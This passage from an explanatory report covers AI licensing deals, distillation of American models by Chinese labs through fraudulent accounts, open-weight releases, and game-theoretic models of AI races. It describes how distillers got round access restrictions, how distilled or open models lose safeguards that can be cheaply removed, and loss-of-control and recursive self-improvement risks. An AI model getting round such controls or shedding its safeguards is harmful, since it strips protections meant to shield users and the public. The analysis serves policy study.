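A buyer can test weights as easily as access, but Arrow pointed out that any buyer of information can reproduce it at little or no cost and become a competing seller. One licensee that leaks or resells the weights can therefore destroy the leader's market. Arrow also observed that using information productively tends to reveal part of it. This applies even to metered access, because a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation.

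### AI licences in 2025 and 2026

Developers usually sell frontier models through metered access, and the leading ones use contract terms to prevent the boomerang effect. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, bar customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing models without express approval. Its *K12 terms*, for schools, include the same restriction. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, apart from a "Permitted Exception". These terms let a company sell the use of a model to almost anyone while trying to keep the research behind it to itself, but they are hard to enforce against distillation.

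Microsoft's licence from OpenAI resembles a fixed-fee licence. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, so it owes no royalty on additional use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company would "fully exploit" its access, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*. This fits the model, in which a licensee that pays nothing per unit produces more and competes harder.

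Other parts of the deal soften the competition. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it bears part of the loss when it takes OpenAI's customers. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. The licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same models to others.

Apple's arrangement with Google gives the licensee more control over the technology. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (2025). A flat annual payment is a fixed fee, although *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a report that the companies structured the deal as a cloud contract.

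9to5Mac, citing The Information, reported that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models. The Apple executive Amar Subramanya said that the company had refined its models using Gemini's outputs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple paid for permission to do this, which is a form of distillation that other developers' terms forbid.

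Katz and Shapiro's result assumes that the two firms sell to the same customers, so it doesn't necessarily rule out this deal, even though Google's models were well ahead of Apple's. Apple mainly sells devices and doesn't offer its models to businesses as a rival to Gemini, so Google loses few sales by licensing to Apple. Google is therefore closer to Arrow's outside inventor, though the comparison isn't exact because the two companies do compete over phones and assistants.

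The deal only partly supports Gallini's argument. Apple has less need to develop its own frontier model, but it still trains models on its own data for its own chips. Apple runs its most capable model on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, so it also depends on Google for computing power.

Licences between American and Chinese companies are harder to find. According to iClarified's *Apple Trained Its Own AI Model for China With Alibaba's Support* (2026), Apple has reportedly trained a separate model for the Chinese market with help from Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. Apple is not a frontier developer, and the reported help came from Alibaba, so the deal doesn't show whether the US government would let an American leader license its best model to a Chinese rival.

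In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling even metered access to companies with majority Chinese owners, wherever they operate, and gave security as a reason. In the model's terms, Anthropic acted as though L were larger than the most those customers would pay.

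## How rivals obtain a model without paying: distillation and open release

A rival can sometimes free-ride on a developer's research even when the developer refuses to sell it access to a model. In February 2026, five months after it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had been collecting its model's answers without its consent to improve their own models. Other developers choose to publish their model weights, so anyone can use the results of their research without paying.

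### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's developer writes a large set of questions or tasks, collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until the student produces similar answers by itself. If this works, the student also improves on similar tasks that were not in the set.

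Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

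The original method, which Google researchers developed in 2015, transfers more information per answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the original method trains the student to match all of these. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 20%, the student learns that the second was also a reasonable choice. A customer of a commercial model usually sees only the word that came out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert therefore describes today's distillation as synthetic data, or training data written by a model, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

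Besides having a stronger "teacher" model answer questions, developers use it to invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data and grade the student's own attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS. Grading is especially useful for hard tasks, because almost any model can check a simple sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being converted to another programming language.

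Distillation saves the student's developer money because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments and the expert-written data. Leading companies distill their own models for the same reason. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones.

Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, its training methods or the chips that run it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that it can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't be used to steal a whole model. The student's developer still needs a good model to start from, and the student improves mainly on the kinds of task the developer asked the teacher about. When the teacher's owner releases a better model, the developer has to repeat the process. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily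 on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

Distillation may not transfer a model's safeguards. A student model can learn to write software from a teacher model without learning which requests to refuse, and Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original protections.

### What American companies and officials report

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed them to three laboratories.

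| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek is the best known of the three but made less than 1% of the exchanges.

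Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model, and concludes that the campaigns were large enough to matter. That seems right for MiniMax, but DeepSeek collected only about 1 to 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length.

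These answers were cheap compared with the research behind them. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable model in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $20 million, while leading models cost hundreds of millions to develop. A distiller may pay the normal price for each answer, but unlike Apple in its deal with Google, it doesn't pay for permission to train on the answers.

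Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with all three laboratories. But other companies have reported similar activity, and Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the evidence strong. OpenAI told the House select committee on China in a February letter that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes the letter. Google reported one campaign of over 100,000 prompts but didn't name the company responsible.

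By April the three American rivals had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This kind of cooperation is fairly easy to sustain because warnings take little effort to pass on, members can withhold them from non-members, and each company gains if a laboratory it has blocked can't simply turn to a competitor. But CNAS notes that the law and the companies' privacy promises to customers limit what they can tell one another.

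The White House took up the complaint in a memo on 23 April. Kratsios, the US science adviser, warned that distillers could sell products that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. He also doubted that the copied abilities would hold up as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

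The administration defended open-weight models the same week. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests this distinction could let the administration punish particular Chinese companies without restricting the open models that American businesses use.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies saw the practice as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

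In November, Reuters published a review of distillation in China based on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The reporters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, where companies have software to automate it and specialists to prepare the data. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. The review is better evidence that distillation is common than that it is fraudulent, since researchers who name their teacher model in a published paper are not hiding it.

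### Replies from China, and the unsettled law

China's government has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. In July its Ministry of Commerce dismissed them as lacking evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry pointed out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, presumably to argue that there is little time to copy anything. This is a reasonable point about any single American model, but it is less convincing about distillation in general, since a laboratory can collect answers from a series of models and, if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, switch to a new one within a day.

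In September the ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also offered talks. Chinese regulators had told American officials in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments.

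The ministry adds that American companies distil Chinese models too. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models on Claude's answers without approval.

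American companies also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Musk said it was standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. Validation can mean testing one model against another rather than training on its answers, but the two can look alike from outside.

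Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy for training their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Just Security replies that authors can sue in American courts, while the Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts and may pass what they learn to the Chinese military. These differences are reason enough for Washington to act, but they don't show that the American laboratories have paid for everything they use.

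It isn't clear whether distillation breaks American trade-secret law. The law lets a company buy a competitor's product and study how it works, and sending questions to a public model looks similar. But a US appeals court held in 2020 that taking public information could be improper if a program collected far more of it than any person could. The defendants had gathered 43 million insurance quotes in four days. The law firm Beck Reed Riden knew of no published decision on distillation itself, and considered it an open question whether breaking a model's terms of service makes the copying unlawful.

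The position of later users is even less certain. A start-up might build a product on an open-weight model and later learn that the model's developer had distilled it from Claude. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) would sanction laboratories that commit large-scale fraud but would not target distillation itself, partly because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

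### How much Chinese progress depends on it

Nobody has measured how much distilled data improves Chinese models. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without that data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles. This could mean programming ability is easier to distil, but it could equally mean Chinese companies put their limited resources into the abilities customers pay for.

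People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary cause. Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. CNAS counters that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it didn't help. Their effort is good evidence that distillation helps them, but little evidence of how much.

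The best recent clue is a delay at Z.ai after American companies improved their defences. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At the time of the article, Z.ai hoped to finish by the end of the year, a delay of only a month or so. The same article reports that Moonshot fears the time between its releases could grow from six months to a year or longer, but attributes this to losing access to foreign computing power.

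Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Laboratories might also switch to other teacher models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT.

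### Why developers give models away

An open-weight release gives competitors more than distillation could, because they receive the model itself. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all release the weights of models that were expensive to train, for several commercial reasons.

One reason to release a model openly is to encourage adoption. Outside developers find faults in a free model, adapt it and build tools for it, which makes it more useful to the next user. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US congressional commission USCC, describes this as a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. If enough companies design their software around one family of models, that family becomes a standard, and its developer has an advantage in selling to them later.

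Giving away a model can also increase a company's sales of something else. Suppose an AI service is worth 10 to a customer and requires both a model and computing time. If the model's owner charges 6, a cloud company can charge no more than 4 for the computing. If the cloud company gives away an equally good model, it can charge up to 10. This reasoning applies to Alibaba, which develops Qwen and sells cloud computing. It applies less to a laboratory without a cloud business, because other companies can run its model and keep the income.

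Open release also puts pressure on the leader's prices. In July, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, Z.ai $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek $0.87 for V4, compared with Anthropic's $50 for Fable. A follower gives up less than a leader would by publishing its weights, because it couldn't charge the leader's price anyway. It may also win customers who won't send their data to China, since they can run the model on their own servers.

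These strategies may not be profitable in the long run. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million, according to its financial adviser, but Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of the Chinese companies' business models as uncertain.

Governments may be willing to cover the losses. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models in American companies. They describe open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, supported by state investment funds and subsidised computing power. As evidence they cite an instruction from China's State Council, its cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". DW, the German broadcaster, gives a simpler explanation, though both could be true. It says Chinese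 companies turned to open, "good enough" models because American chip restrictions kept them from competing at the very top.

The most obvious free-riders are the companies that use these models. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. If the committees are right about the subsidies, the Chinese state is partly funding the models Airbnb uses for customer service.

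Competing developers benefit too. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot, a Beijing company. If Moonshot's models contain abilities distilled from Claude, some of Anthropic's research may have reached another American company through Moonshot.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) examined the case for sharing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He treated openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions, because a developer can be open about one and secretive about another.

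Bostrom expected most openness to be good for society in the short term. Ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy, so charging for them excludes people who could benefit. He recognised that openness can weaken the incentive to invest, but noted that companies have private reasons to publish, such as attracting researchers who want credit for their work.

Bostrom's main worry was the period when developers approach very advanced AI. A developer with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety and still finish first. If openness keeps developers close together, the leader could lose the race by taking any safety measure that causes delay. Openness about code and science might therefore make a dangerous race more likely, even though it also makes the technology harder for a small group to monopolise. Bostrom was more favourable towards openness about safety techniques and goals, which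 can reduce danger without helping rivals as much.

American companies' use of Chinese models supports the first part of his analysis. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those it spent at least $5,000 running. The House committees acknowledge that companies choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination. According to the Chinese ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access.

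Some evidence supports his worry too. The committees report that in September 2026 an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model about as good at building cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the wide availability of this capability by about five months. The committees add that anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. If the model had been closed, the company that controlled it could have refused dangerous requests.

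The case doesn't fit Bostrom's argument exactly, because he was concerned with openness reducing the leader's advantage, but today the followers are publishing their weights. Z.ai would have been just as close to Anthropic had it kept the model to itself. Its release increased the number of other parties with the same ability, all of whom now have to use it responsibly.

The House committees are more worried about dependence. They compare Chinese models to the Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The comparison is strongest where a model is hidden inside another product. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model, for example, became public only after an independent developer identified it.

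The comparison is weaker when it comes to switching suppliers. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model within a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it, even if the developer later changes its policy. The developer's power comes from its control over future versions, and the committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

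The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also call for an American open-weight programme. This would give American companies an alternative, but Chinese laboratories could download the resulting models and train on them too.

### How far copying reduces the return on research

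Just Security argues that copying undermines the leading developers' business, since they spend billions on training and recover the money by selling access to models that nobody else has. How much they lose depends on how soon a cheaper rival appears.

Suppose a model costs 600 to develop and brings in 100 a month for ten months, until its developer replaces it. A cheap rival of similar quality cuts that income to 40 a month.

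| Rival arrives after | Total income | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months or later | 1,000 | 400 |
| 8 months | 880 | 280 |
| 5 months | 700 | 100 |
| 3 months | 580 | −20 |

Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 range from about three months to nine, so the leader in this example could make almost anything from a loss to a healthy profit. Distillation causes only part of the damage. The leader loses 60 for each month that distillation takes off the lag. If it shortens the lag from six months to five, copying costs the leader 60 and ordinary competition costs 240. Open release adds to the loss by lowering the price of the rival's model.

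Copying has evidently not stopped the leading developers from investing in frontier research. DW puts the spending of American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, at hundreds of billions of dollars. They may keep investing because many customers will pay more than three times as much for Fable as for Kimi K3, and because a copy can't come out before the original. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations have come from the organisations with the most computing power, which gives investors reason to expect the present leaders to produce the next ones too.

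High spending doesn't prove, however, that companies lose little from copying. They might have invested even more without it, or they may be hoping for a much larger prize later. If that prize is a lasting lead in very advanced AI, a few months of lost sales would hardly affect their decision to invest.

Easy copying might even make the race less intense, as weaker patents would. In a model by Gan, full openness removes the reason to race. The leaders have responded to copying by sharing less. Many American developers now hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because it is valuable training data, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on universities, security researchers and start-ups that want access. Toner warns that such defences are also likely to block some legitimate customers.

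## Whether the choice to race is a prisoner's dilemma

Better defences against copying don't prevent free-riding on restraint, and many people who defend racing think nothing can. They see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, just as each developer in the safety-test example did better by not contributing.

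### Two parties and four outcomes

Suppose two companies or two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome, with a party's own result first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Party holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Party races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the party gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the party gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The rival faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. They would each get 3 if both held back, but that isn't an equilibrium, because either could gain 2 by racing. Players who meet repeatedly can discourage racing by punishing those who do it, but a party that wins a race to very advanced AI may never have to play again.

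### Adding a catastrophe that hurts both

These numbers leave out the main reason for holding back. Suppose racing can cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of control over a powerful AI system, that lowers each party's payoff by D. The chance of catastrophe is p if one party races and p + q if both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Party holds back | 3, 3 | −pD, 5 − pD |
| Party races | 5 − pD, −pD | 1 − (p + q)D, 1 − (p + q)D |

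Racing against a restrained rival gives a party 5 − pD instead of 3, so racing is better only if pD is below 2. If the rival is already racing, the party faces the risk p whatever it does. Joining the race gains it 1 but adds qD to its expected loss, so racing is better only if qD is below 1. If D is 20, racing is better only when p is below 10% in the first case and q is below 5% in the second.

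The parties face one of four games, depending on which side of each threshold the risks fall. In all the examples below, D = 20 and each party gets 3 if they hold back together.

| p | q | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4 | −1 | −0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 2% | 2 | −3 | −2.4 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 10% | 4 | −1 | −2 | Chicken |
| 15% | 10% | 2 | −3 | −4 | Restraint always best |

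In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to hold back needs a penalty for cheating. Racing alone brings 4 here, instead of the 3 from holding back together, so the penalty has to exceed 1.

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. In a race with this structure, each party wants to do what its rival does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. The parties need reassurance that the other will hold back more than they need penalties for racing.

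In Chicken, named after drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves, each party wants to race only if the other holds back. In equilibrium one races and the other holds back, but both may race if each expects the other to hold back. When restraint is always best, a party holds back even if its rival races, and no agreement is necessary.

Cooperation can still be hard to achieve in a stag hunt. In the example, a party that holds back instead of racing gains 1 if its rival also holds back and loses 0.6 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will hold back too. If p is 11% instead of 15%, the gain shrinks to 0.2 and the party needs to be more than 75% confident.

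### Why researchers disagree about the game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma", also called a stag hunt. It accepts the usual argument for racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argues that this advantage would also make the race extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, a few people could use it to end democracy at home.

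In the illustrative payoff table, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These numbers aren't estimates. They assume that the risk, pD, is large, and someone who thinks it is small can fill in the table differently.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game that can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries compete to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. They have equal chances of building it first if they choose the same speed, but if only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country (0.5 − x) times the difference in value between coming first and second. If this gain exceeds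 the shared harm from the added danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, it is a stag hunt.

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 40, and x is 30%. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the second country can cheaply copy or license the technology, so that second place is worth 80, the gain falls to 0.2 × 20 = 4, and a smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable.

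Abraham and colleagues assume that a second racer adds no danger, so q is zero, which rules out both chicken and a game where restraint is always best. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, examines that assumption for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Each party gains 1 from starting the process and causes expected damage r to each party. If the damage is additive, two projects cause each party damage of 2r. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, starting the process harms the party that starts it even if its rival does nothing, so restraint is always best. Below 0.5, both parties gain from going ahead.

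The risks from separate systems may not add together, because it might be that either all such systems escape control or none do. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles might as well enjoy some too. With r above 1, this is a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes.

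The candle example fits a common defence of racing, that the other side will race anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop. An American official who would gladly stop if China did therefore has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely disaster must be for the prisoner's dilemma to become a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Both figures assume that a mutual pause eliminates the risk. If holding back only cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to 10%, racing adds 5 percentage points, and only that increase counts toward the threshold. Someone can therefore expect AI to be very dangerous and still find that racing is in their interest.

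Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. For a state to pause while its rival races, the harm must exceed about 8.9 times that value. If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

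Unequal states can face different incentives. In the same winner-takes-all race, a leader far ahead would join a pause at any cost of catastrophe. A state far behind would join only if that cost were above about 4.2, because racing against a paused leader could more than quadruple its small chance of winning. Below that threshold, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

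Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also conclude that countries face a stag hunt, but for a different reason. They point out that one country's use of an AI model needn't prevent another's, so countries can gain by working together. This is a good argument for trade and shared access. It is a less convincing argument for restraint, because two countries can't both be ahead, even if they can both use the same model.

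### The case for racing

Defenders of racing can dispute several of the numbers. The investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen have each made a version of the argument that a rival will press ahead, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

Some defenders of racing think the risk is low, or that the benefits of going faster outweigh it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this case before criticising it. Advanced AI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and delay would postpone these benefits. Safety researchers may also need more capable models to study and to assist them, in which case slowing AI development would slow safety research too. If these benefits raised the value of a mutual race from 1 to 4 before counting the risk, both parties would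 prefer it to mutual restraint as long as p + q stayed below 5%, and the choice to race would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

Others accept a substantial risk but put a very high value on the lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If racing alone were worth 13 instead of 5, racing would be the better choice against a restrained rival up to a risk of 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that AGI might not give its first owner a decisive enough advantage for complete domination.

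The strongest argument for racing is distrust of rivals, because it can persuade even people who take the danger seriously. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner as calling the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made a similar objection after a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute pointed out that, shortly after the call, the head of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

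Suppose a party that holds back alone gets −10 instead of 0, before counting the risk of catastrophe. With p at 15% and q at 2%, the game is still a stag hunt, because the change doesn't make racing more attractive against a rival that holds back. But a party now needs to be about 91% confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, up from 37.5%. Few governments could be that sure of an adversary without a reliable way to check what it is doing.

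Katzke and Futerman show how a rational state might race despite the danger. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Racing then looks safer, unless an agreement can reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

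Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and add that a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race too. This is a good reason to seek an agreement before racing, but it leaves open what a government should do if it can't reach one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. This cooperation would depend on both governments recognising those risks.

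### When the two sides see different risks

In most of these models, both parties estimate the danger equally. In practice their estimates may differ, and one party may be playing a stag hunt while the other plays a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an American laboratory believes that p is 15% and a Chinese one believes it is 5%, and both put q at 2%. The Chinese laboratory races whatever the American one does. If the American laboratory knows this, it races too, because by its own estimates holding back alone is worth −3 and joining the race −2.4. It would have kept an agreement to hold back if the Chinese laboratory had been willing to do the same.

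If the American laboratory thinks q is 10%, it holds back even though its rival races. The more worried party then gives up the lead, and the less worried party still puts the world at risk.

Being unsure of a rival's beliefs can have the same effect as a real disagreement. Two laboratories might both put p at 15%, but if each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other does, both fall short of the 37.5% confidence they need to hold back, and both race. Publishing evidence of danger can help, provided each side also learns that the other believes it.

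Even within one country, the heads of AI companies describe the risk differently. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers are about the total risk from AI, not the part that racing adds, but they show why reasonable people could fall on different sides of a 10% threshold.

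### Concern for relative gains

The games so far assume that each party cares only about its own result. States often care about relative gains as well, meaning how well they do compared with their rivals. One way to include this is to subtract a fraction of the rival's result from a state's own. Racing alone then looks better because it leaves the rival worse off, and a shared catastrophe looks less bad because the rival suffers too. With D = 20, the thresholds rise quickly:

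| Weight on the rival's result | Racing pays against a restrained rival if p is below | Racing pays against a racer if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 18% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 30% |

At a weight of 1, the catastrophe cancels out and the state always races. Few leaders would regard the destruction of both countries as a draw, so this calculation probably exaggerates the effect. A state might instead compare itself with its rival only on the ordinary gains from AI and count the catastrophe in full. With a weight of 0.5, the thresholds would be 17.5% and 15%, still well above those for a state that ignores its rival's gains.

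Concern for relative gains also limits the agreements a state will accept. In the stag hunt example, mutual restraint is worth 6 in total and mutual racing is worth −2.4 to each side. A state that cares only about its own result would prefer any share of the 6, even nothing, to a race. If it subtracts half of its rival's result (catastrophe included) from its own, it needs a share of at least 1.2. The follower would therefore reject a freeze that left the leader with 5 and the follower with 1, even though its own result would be far better than in a race.

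*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists an "unwarranted focus on relative gains" among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation. Correcting this misconception may help companies that wrongly see every gain by a competitor as a loss for themselves. States often have good reason to worry about relative gains, because a rival that gains more today may be able to threaten them later.

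### Five factors that favour cooperation

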